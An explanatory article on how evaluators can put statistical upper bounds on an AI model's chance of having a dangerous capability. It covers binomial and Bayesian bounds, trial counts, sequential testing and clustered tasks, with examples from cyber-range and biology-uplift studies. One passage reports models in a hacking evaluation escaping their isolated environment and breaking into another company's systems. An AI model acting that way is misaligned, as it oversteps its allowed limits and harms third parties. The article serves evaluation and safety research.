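# Upper bounds on the probability that an AI model has a dangerous capability

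## What a pass rate measures and what an upper bound must cover

Before a powerful AI model is released, developers and government institutes often test whether it could help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Evaluators call such an ability a dangerous capability. Most test results are pass rates, meaning the share of trials or test items on which the model succeeded. Sometimes a developer or regulator wants to make the stronger claim that the model lacks the ability, or that it succeeds no more often than some stated rate. Such a claim is an upper bound. It may rest on the same trials as the pass rate, but it needs much more support because it has to cover attempts that nobody made.

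*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous only if it eases a constraint that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, does little for a person without centrifuges but could matter to a state that has them.

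### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators and outside experts first work out who might do what harm with the model, and what currently stops them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's description of how its member companies test their models, calls this step threat modelling. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they build a proxy task, which is a safe stand-in for the harmful one. For example, they might build a sealed copy of a hospital network, with a flaw that an intruder could exploit and a file that only an intruder could read. They then choose the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort they will use to draw out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. With that set-up fixed, they run a number of independent trials, each from a fresh start, and score each one as a success or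 a failure.

Developers use the scores to help decide whether a model can be released and with what safeguards. Several have published safety frameworks that name the capabilities they would regard as intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's standard example is significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If an assessment finds that a model has one of these capabilities, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards or security measures, and others require a second assessment with the safeguards in place. If it finds that the model does not, the developer may go ahead without them. A release therefore often depends on a negative finding, and an upper bound is an attempt to quantify that finding by limiting the probability that the model has the capability.

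### Three readings of "the probability of a dangerous capability"

Suppose a model attempts the hospital task ten times and fails every time, so its pass rate is zero. People can mean at least three different things by "the probability that the model has the dangerous capability", and the ten failures bear on each of them differently.

Someone may want to know how often the model succeeds per attempt. The pass rate is only a sample of this. Behind it lies the tested rate, the true success probability per attempt under the evaluators' own set-up, and a tested rate well above zero can easily produce ten failures. If it were 10%, ten straight failures would turn up about 35% of the time; if it were 25%, still more than 5% of the time. The usual calculation gives an upper confidence bound of about 26% at the 95% level. (The 95% describes the rule, which yields a bound below the true rate in at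 most 5% of repetitions. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate lies under 26%.)

The tested rate may also be lower than the rate that matters, because a user with better tools or more patience could get more out of the same model than the evaluators did. The reachable rate is the highest success probability per attempt that any relevant user or attacker could obtain. Ten failures give a loose upper bound on the tested rate, but they bound the reachable rate only if the evaluators tried about as hard and as skilfully as the most capable of these users would.

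An attacker rarely stops after one attempt, so someone responsible for hospitals may care more about a campaign, a series of attempts at the same goal of which only one needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p = 1%, a model fails all of ten trials about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

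Finally, "probability" can mean a credence, a degree of belief that the model has the capability. Estimating it requires more than the ten failures. It also requires a prior (a probability held before the test), a cut-off for what counts as having the capability, and an estimate of how often the test would detect the capability in a model that has it. If the model is small and old, ten failures confirm what everyone expected. If it has already solved harder hacking tasks, evaluators might instead suspect a problem with the test, such as a crashed tool or refusals that nobody logged separately.

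### How a bound differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of test items that people use to compare models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a benchmark is useful if its scores still separate stronger models from weaker ones, whatever the absolute level of the scores. An upper bound, however, concerns the absolute level. A test on which every model scores between 0% and 2% is nearly useless for ranking, but if the items are network intrusions, the difference between 2% and 0.02% may determine whether a model needs safeguards.

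Developers use benchmark comparisons in release decisions. A developer may show that a new model scores consistently below one it already judged safe to release, and infer that the new model is no more dangerous. This seems reasonable for weaker models, but it relies on the earlier judgement and can't be used for a model that scores above all its predecessors. For such models, the Frontier Model Forum describes more expensive methods, which test for specific skills whose absence would block an attack or simulate large parts of the threat from end to end.

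An average score also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. A model that scores 2% over a hundred hacking tasks may have a 2% chance at each of them, or it may solve two of them every time and never solve the other 98. An attacker who can choose a target will look for one that resembles those two, so a bound on the average does not bound what this attacker can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises a related worry about where the test items come from. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, it will probably score about the same on further questions from that set. Real attacks do not come from any such set, and the model could perform considerably better on them.

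A fair comparison between models also requires the same prompts and tools for each, whereas a bound requires the strongest set-up that a relevant user could find. The set-up can change even how models rank. *We Need a Science of Evals*, an early 2024 essay by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an example from the end of 2023, with models that are now long out of date. Google's Gemini Ultra had set a record on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a new method for combining sampled answers. But OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher when both models answered 32 times and the majority answer counted. Days after Gemini Ultra's record, Microsoft published a prompting method that narrowly beat it.

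This dependence on the set-up is a nuisance when ranking models, but it is a bigger problem for an upper bound, because a set-up that nobody has tried might beat the ones in the test. It also matters whose set-up the bound covers. A commenter on Apollo's essay distinguished what people can get from a model with today's tools, what they could get in a few years if the model were widely available, and what the model could do if it were pursuing aims of its own. These are different reachable rates, and a claim is hard to use if it doesn't specify which one it bounds.

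In a ranking, overrating a model does roughly as much damage as underrating it. By contrast, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a preprint on how to measure the help that AI gives to people who intend harm, treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm and would therefore reverse some habits of behavioural science. It recommends samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. It also recommends reporting raw results beside results adjusted for multiple tests, since a strict adjustment can hide a real risk. But false alarms also do harm. Apollo's essay notes that holding back a model can cost a company a great deal of money and that the company may then fight the decision in court, so an evaluator who errs on the side of caution will need to defend the method as well as the result.

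### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model can do something if there is at least one set-up in which it does it, so one real success proves the capability. A list of failures cannot prove that the model lacks the capability, because some set-ups always remain untested, including those that use prompts nobody has written or tools nobody has built.

Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the ability, which gives a lower bound on what it can do. They consider upper bounds out of reach for current methods, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's abilities. A model that fails a task may succeed after further training, or with better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act in steps) or added material in the prompt. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*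 (2023) had already listed some of the same problems, including threats that nobody has thought of and abilities that researchers have not yet noticed in a model.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative safety margin above it. This is sensible, but a lower bound doesn't help anyone choose how wide the margin should be. In the hospital example the lower bound is zero, and it would be zero for any other model that failed the same ten trials, whether its true pass rate was one in ten or one in a billion.

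Successes also need careful interpretation, because the model may have guessed or found a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real network. A single success shows that the rate is above zero but reveals little about its size. A recent preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), works this out for 520 trials and two candidate rates of harmful outputs, one half the other. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output in 520 trials favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, and a clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of about 1.3. Neither is strong evidence. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single harmful output favours the lower rate, because the higher one predicts about five. As the preprint also stresses, a harmful output that others can reproduce still helps show whether the model is able to produce it, which no run of failures can do.

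Some people who work on biological risk describe an asymmetry that appears to run the opposite way. According to the essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a model that fails the usual tests is probably safe, while a model that passes them may or may not be dangerous. I think the two views are compatible if we distinguish the proxy task from the real harm.

Passing a proxy task proves that a model can do that task, but not that it could cause real harm. Failing an easy task that every attacker would need to do suggests that the model can't carry out the whole attack, provided that the evaluators elicited its abilities well. Barnett and Thiergart would dispute even this inference, because a model that barely fails every component task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, has asked for more demanding tests that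 can "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks.

### A laboratory trial with a null result

A randomized trial in biology shows how much uncertainty can remain after a negative finding. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using language models.

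The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that carries a fluorescent protein, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

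The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance, so the study found no significant benefit from AI. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, but also with models raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

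Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned. It suggests that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this sort by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the whole core sequence has the same upper end by coincidence.) The analysis gives a probability of 85.5% that the models helped at all. Some of the detailed results also favored the group with models, in which 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% of the group without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

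The trial was too small for the completion rates that occurred. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This is why *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests over statements of "no significant difference". In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The main result would have passed if the limit had been a tripling of the success rate, but failed if it had been a doubling.

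The figure of 2.62 describes only an average over novices who used the models very unevenly; 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. A capable attacker might do better than the average, although heavier use did not predict success at cell culture in this trial. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against taking the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". On the other hand, a novice acting alone would probably have finished less often than the participants, who were given an equipped laboratory, never had to acquire materials, and worked on separate and partly simplified tasks.

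The choice of proxy matters too. CSIS compares the trial with a study of written work, in which the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for people with only the internet. Writing a protocol and carrying it out are different obstacles, so a bound on how much a model helps with one does not limit how much it might help with the other.

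### Whether evaluations should aim at bounds at all

Upper bounds are hard to support, which raises the question of whether evaluators should try. This question came up in the comments under *We Need a Science of Evals*, where Apollo had written that evaluations often aim to estimate an upper bound on capabilities. Apollo took aviation as its model and hoped that a mature field could state, for instance, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

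L Rudolf L, one of the commenters, objected that setting an upper bound means claiming that no set-up exists in which the model shows the dangerous capability, a claim evaluators can seldom support. Finding one set-up in which the model does show it is much simpler, and he thought such evidence could drive much of the policy that Apollo wanted. One response to the worry that demonstrations leave society without guarantees, he suggested, was to get very good at finding the frightening ones quickly. He also doubted the comparison with aircraft. Engineers know the conditions in which a plane will fly, design for those and keep the plane within them. Developers might similarly restrict the operating conditions of AI models, though he conceded that these vary in far more ways than temperature and pressure do.

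Apollo answered that it cared about both demonstrations and bounds. It mainly argued that even if evaluators insist that a failed search for a demonstration is not evidence that a capability is absent, others will treat it as evidence, especially when a release depends on not failing the tests. Apollo thought it better to address that problem from the start. For aircraft, it had in mind statements such as "a wing will break on average once in ten million flight miles within a given temperature range."

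L Rudolf L then admitted that he had read more emphasis on upper bounds into the essay than it contained, and agreed that it is worth trying to establish claims of the form "the model will never do X". He still expected that, by default, skilled testers would have a good chance of finding a demonstration if a model were truly dangerous, and he was not convinced that effective policy needs claims as strong as "never".

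Much of his case rests on that expectation, and later events give it mixed support. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident showed, without the need for a confidence interval, that these models could break into a real network. But the evidence came from an actual intrusion, and the testers had not demonstrated the ability safely beforehand.

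A policy built on demonstrations also gives no guidance on whether to release a model when the search finds nothing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, observe that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot. When they applied their statistical tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied, which is close to what Apollo feared.

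L Rudolf L seems right that no amount of testing will show that no set-up could draw out a dangerous capability. A useful bound can make the narrower claim that the success rate per attempt is below a stated figure, at a stated confidence, for a stated set-up and class of users. Barnett and Thiergart, though sceptical, nearly accept this for human misuse. If evaluators could reliably draw out more of a model's abilities than the relevant attackers could, perhaps because only the evaluators can fine-tune it or use a version without safety training, their failures would be some evidence of what those attackers could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and evaluators would lose their advantage if someone stole the model's weights. The condition is harder to meet for a model that pursues its own aims, because the evaluators would have to be better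 at drawing out its abilities than the model is at using them.

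## What can be concluded when every trial fails

An evaluator can turn a run of failures into an upper bound by asking how high the true success rate could be before such a run became surprising. If a model succeeds with probability p per attempt, it fails any one trial with probability 1 − p and fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the smaller this probability. The evaluator picks a level α, usually 5%, and finds the p at which the probability has dropped to α:

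(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When a model fails all n independent trials, the upper bound on its success rate is the rate that would produce n straight failures 5% of the time. Any higher rate would produce them less often, so the evaluator rules it out at 95% confidence. Ten failures give a bound of 25.9%, a hundred give 2.95%, and 520 give 0.57%, or roughly one success in 174 attempts.

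For larger n, the bound is close to −ln(α)/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With α at 5%, the numerator is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, reports that medical authors had discussed the rule since 1975. For twenty trials, the rule gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. For ten trials, it gives 30%, and the exact formula is better. At 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6.

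Surgeons needed the rule because they kept reporting complication rates of zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. Eypasch and colleagues point out that the limit is high for a small series because its surgeons had operated on too few people to rule out a high rate, not because they were more dangerous. Similarly, when a model fails all ten trials, its observed success rate is zero, and the 25.9% bound is an upper limit on its true rate rather than an estimate of it.

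The formula holds only if the trials are independent, share one success rate and are scored correctly. Positive dependence between trials raises the true upper bound. The evaluator also has to count whole attempts as trials, so ten long attacks on a network are ten trials, however many commands the model typed in each.

### When some trials succeed

The same reasoning works when a few trials succeed. The evaluator raises p until the chance of seeing k or fewer successes in n trials falls to α. The resulting p is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. A single success raises the bound from 25.9% to 39.4% in ten trials, and from 2.95% to 4.66% in a hundred.

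In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This result puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 61%, because a model with that rate would succeed three or fewer times in ten only 5% of the time. The corresponding lower bound is about 9%, so ten attempts are too few to establish whether the model succeeds in most of its attempts or in fewer than one in ten.

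No earlier model had finished the course, so AISI's results also include several models with zero successes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed all ten attempts, so the upper bound on each model's success rate is 25.9%. The completion counts alone can't establish that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two had the same success rate and made ten attempts each, with three successes in total, all three would be Mythos Preview's about 10% of the time. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is stronger evidence of a difference.

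Each bound also applies only to the computing budget used in the attempts. AISI ran three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), but only 5 times each with up to 100 million. Zero successes in 15 attempts gives a bound of 18.1%, and zero in 5 gives 45.1%. The looser bound therefore covers the larger budget, which an attacker would prefer because models kept making progress as the token budget grew.

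A bound also applies only to the version of the model that evaluators tested. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 85%. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large between their results would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result on AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", is harder to attribute to chance. The newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before, including the April version of Mythos Preview.

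Something similar happened in December 2026 with "Zero Energy", a harder simulation that AISI had expected to last much longer. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. (A configuration error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended.) When every run succeeds, the zero-success formula can be reversed to give a lower bound on the probability of success, which is 78% for 12 out of 12. Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its upper bound can't be calculated. It would be 22% after 12 failed attempts and 63% after three.

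Before comparing published bounds, it helps to check whether they are one-sided. Many reports give a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. After ten failures in ten trials, the upper end of that interval is 30.8%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 25.9%.

### The Bayesian version

To calculate the probability that a model's success rate is below a given figure, an analyst needs a prior distribution over the possible rates. The simplest, the uniform prior, treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the rate exceeds p is then (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper credible bound of 23.8% after ten failures. The credible bound after n failures equals the confidence bound after n + 1, so the two are nearly the same in large samples. After a hundred failures, the credible bound is 2.92% and the confidence bound is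 2.95%.

The credible bound and the confidence bound still mean different things. If a large collection of models had true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each model were given ten trials, 95% of those that failed all ten would have a true rate below 23.8%. This is the credible bound. The confidence bound's guarantee holds for a single model with any fixed rate, over imagined repetitions of the test, and it allows the bound to be too low at most 5% of the time. The credible bound does not quite meet that standard. A model with a true rate of 24% would fail all ten trials 6.4% of the time, and each time the analyst would report a bound that was slightly too low.

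Few people believe that all success rates are equally likely, as the uniform prior assumes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that this prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. Statisticians also describe other priors as noninformative, meaning that they are supposed to have little influence on the answer. One common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 100% and gives an upper bound of 17.1% after ten failures. More extreme priors of the same family can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. When there are no successes, the bound therefore depends heavily on the prior, and calling the prior noninformative does not make the analysis objective.

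Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what people already know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analyst who expects the new agent to be similar, with a 95% chance that its rate is below 0.75%, gets a credible bound of 0.11%. Most of that sixteenfold reduction comes from the comparison with the old agent. For an AI model, the comparison would be with earlier models, and "Cooling Tower" shows how quickly such a comparison can go out of date. A developer who reports a credible bound should therefore also report the prior, so that readers can see how much the trials contributed to the bound.

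Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Using that bound, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, they calculated a 5.3% chance. The upper bound looked cautious, but it made the disorder seem about three times less likely. An evaluator who used a high bound on the false-alarm rate to interpret a model's success could similarly underestimate the chance that the model has the capability.

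### How many trials it takes to rule out a rate

Evaluators planning a test first choose the success rate p₀ that they want to rule out. They then need enough trials for (1 − p₀)ⁿ to fall to 5% or less, which is about 3/p₀ trials. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

Whether it is practical to run this many trials depends on the task. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median run on "Zero Energy" took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 about $500,000, which a large developer could pay. Trials with human participants are harder to repeat this many times, since each one may take weeks of a person's time.

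Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a model with a dangerous capability can appear to lack it when the test is too small. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true success rate fails every trial.

| True success rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
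| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The preprint has a single author, but anyone can check these figures with a calculator. Two of the columns match the sizes of real test sets. AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial prompts, has 520 items, and the largest suite that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. In 520 trials, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, but one that succeeds once in a thousand will fail every trial more often than not.

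In a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator tests the hypothesis that the true rate is p₀ or higher. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer successes if the rate were exactly p₀, and the evaluator rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is at most 5%. After n straight failures, the p-value is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The test rejects the hypothesis exactly when p₀ is at or above the Clopper-Pearson bound.

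Framing the evaluation as a test is useful because evaluators can then consider its power, which is the chance that a model truly below the threshold will pass. The minimum design, which runs 299 trials and clears a model only if it never succeeds, has low power. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A developer who plans exactly 299 trials therefore needs the model's rate to be far below 1% to have a good chance of passing. If the evaluators instead run 473 trials and allow one success, the chance of clearing a model at or above the threshold is still at most 5%, but the 0.1% model now passes 92% of the time.

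### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

With some test designs, evaluators can stop as soon as the result is clear. If a test requires the model to fail all 299 trials and it succeeds on the twelfth, the remaining 287 cannot change the result. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024), a preprint on monitoring vaccinations, proves more generally that a test that stops once its outcome is settled has exactly the same power as the fixed-size test.

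Bukkapatnam and Karuturi go further and use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator picks two rates, such as a 1% threshold and a much safer 0.1%, and keeps a running score of how strongly the trials favour the lower one. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), a preprint on monitoring rare events, gives the standard formula. With S successes in n trials and p₁ as the safer rate, the score is

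S · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

In this example each failure adds 0.009 to the score and each success subtracts 2.3. Suppose that the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model at the 1% rate and a 20% chance of not clearing one at 0.1%. Wald's rule then clears the model when the score reaches 2.77 and gives up when it falls to −1.56. An unbroken run of 307 failures is enough to pass. One success sets the model back by about 254 failures, and a success in the first 83 trials ends the test. (Wald's boundaries are approximations. The chance of wrongly clearing a model at 1% here is closer to 5.5%, so an evaluator who needs a strict 5% has to raise the upper boundary a little.)

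Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that, for a model that lacks the capability, their sequential test needs on average up to 40% fewer trials than a fixed test with equal error rates. In the example, a model that never succeeds passes after 307 trials, 35% fewer than the 473 required by the fixed test that tolerates one success. But the minimum design needs only 299. No valid procedure can rule out a 1% success rate after fewer straight failures than that, because a model with that rate fails 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. Sequential testing therefore saves trials only compared with fixed tests that allow an occasional success, though those are the tests with reasonable power.

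### How looking at the data first breaks the guarantee

A problem arises when evaluators decide whether to continue based on the results, but report an ordinary bound as though they had fixed the number of trials in advance. For a threshold of 10%, a test with a fixed number of trials can clear a model after 29 trials with no successes, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. Each test is valid on its own, with at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 10%.

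Suppose the evaluators run 29 trials, extend the test to 46 after seeing one success, and extend it to 61 after seeing a second. The model passes if it meets the standard at any of these three points. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first point. The first extension raises its overall chance of passing to 7.2%, and the second raises it to 9.0%, almost twice the stated limit. The chance rises because each extension gives the model another opportunity to pass without undoing an earlier pass. If the evaluators could keep extending the test indefinitely, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would eventually pass.

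As long as every trial has failed, evaluators may check the results after each one and stop whenever they like without making the bound less reliable, provided they accept the result once a success occurs. A model that succeeds on 10% of trials can get a false bound below 10% only by failing its first 29 trials, which happens less than 5% of the time whether or not evaluators check along the way. A simulation by the blog Decision Science News is consistent with this. For true defect rates between 0.1% and 0.3%, runs that stopped halfway to the first defect gave upper bounds that were almost all above the true rate.

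Choosing which finished results to report is more harmful. Suppose a model's true rate is 26%, just above the bound for ten failures. It fails ten trials in a row about 5% of the time. If the evaluators run five sets of ten, perhaps with small changes to the prompt that make no difference, the chance that at least one set has no successes rises to 22%. If they report only that set, they give a bound of 25.9%, so their bound is wrong about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Pooling all fifty trials and reporting every success fixes this when the changes make no difference. When the changes do make a difference, the sets measure different rates, and a set with no successes is weak evidence about the rate under a prompt that worked.

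Deciding after the fact which runs to count has a similar effect. AISI excluded one GPT-6 Astra run on "Zero Energy" because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. This was reasonable and made little difference, because the model succeeded in the other eleven runs. When every counted run fails, however, an excluded run could have been the only success, so evaluators need an exclusion rule that does not depend on how a run was going. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had planned to run 299 trials or stopped there because the results looked best.

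### Testing several capabilities at once

A developer who tests for five dangerous capabilities faces the same problem without having chosen anything. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is too low can reach 23%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to negative findings. The developer divides the 5% by the number of capabilities and computes each bound at the stricter level. With five capabilities, each bound needs 99% confidence, and zero successes in a hundred trials then bounds each rate at 4.5% instead of 2.95%. To rule out a rate of 1% for every capability, the developer needs 459 failures and no successes on each, instead of 299. The correction works even if the tests are related, for example because the model's hacking skill affects several of them.

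Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from a method by Simes, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a looser limit to each successive one. With five capabilities, the correction is passed if the smallest p-value is at most 1%, or the second smallest is at most 2%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. It is easier to pass than Bonferroni, but it requires assumptions about how the individual tests are related. In its basic form, it supports only the conclusion that at least one of the five rates is below its threshold. A developer who wants to show that a particular capability's rate is below its threshold needs one of the method's extensions.

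No correction for multiple tests is needed if a developer will release a model only when it passes all five. A model whose rate for one capability is above the threshold would have to pass the test for that capability to be released, and the chance of this is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. The correction is needed when the developer will use the five bounds separately, for instance by dropping the safeguards against hacking because the model passed that test while keeping those against biological misuse.

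## When trials are dependent, unrepresentative or wrongly scored

Suppose evaluators give a model ten attempts at each of ten hacking tasks, and all hundred attempts fail. The binomial formula then gives an upper bound of 2.95%, but whether that figure is right depends on what it is meant to describe.

The formula requires independent trials, meaning that, for a given success rate, the outcome of one trial does not change another's chance of success. Repeated attempts at the same task break this condition if the claim is about hacking tasks in general. If the first of ten attempts at a task fails, the task is more likely to be one the model can't do, so the other nine will probably fail too.

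### Ten tasks tried ten times each

If the claim concerns only the ten tasks, pooling the attempts is fine. The model's average success rate over those tasks is below 2.95% at 95% confidence, even if some tasks are much harder than others. The bound still holds in that case because the formula assumes all ten tasks are equally hard, which is when a hundred straight failures are most likely for a given average. For the easiest task, the bound is 25.9%, because the model attempted that task only ten times.

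Evaluators usually want to draw a conclusion about the wider family of tasks from which they sampled these ten at random. In the extreme case, the model solves some tasks in the family every time and the others never. One attempt at each task then shows whether the model can solve it, and the other ninety attempts add no information. The evidence is ten tasks that the model can't solve, so it could still solve up to 25.9% of the tasks in the family every time.

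Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", and warns against computing a standard error as though several answers to one question were separate draws. The table gives the upper bounds for three test designs when every attempt fails. The last column assumes the worst case for how the model's successes cluster.

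| Design | Average over the tested tasks | Easiest tested task | Average over the wider family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10 attempts each | 2.95% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 10 tasks, 1,000 attempts each | 0.03% | 0.3% | 25.9% |
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.95% | 95% | 2.95% |

Extra attempts at the same ten tasks never improve the guarantee for the whole family of tasks. Trying a hundred tasks once each gives an upper bound of 2.95% for the family, however the successes cluster, because each attempt is a new draw from the family, though it provides almost no information about any single task. Evaluators who want to reassure one hospital should attack a copy of its network many times, but a claim about hospital networks in general requires testing many different networks.

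### Measuring how closely attempts are related

Most families of tasks lie between full independence and the extreme case. Statisticians describe where with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. With m attempts per task, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives a rough effective number of trials. With ten attempts per task and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a hundred attempts are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. With 25 attempts per task and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4.

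Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against putting the effective number into the exact binomial formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task around a mean μ. If s = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all m attempts at a task fail is

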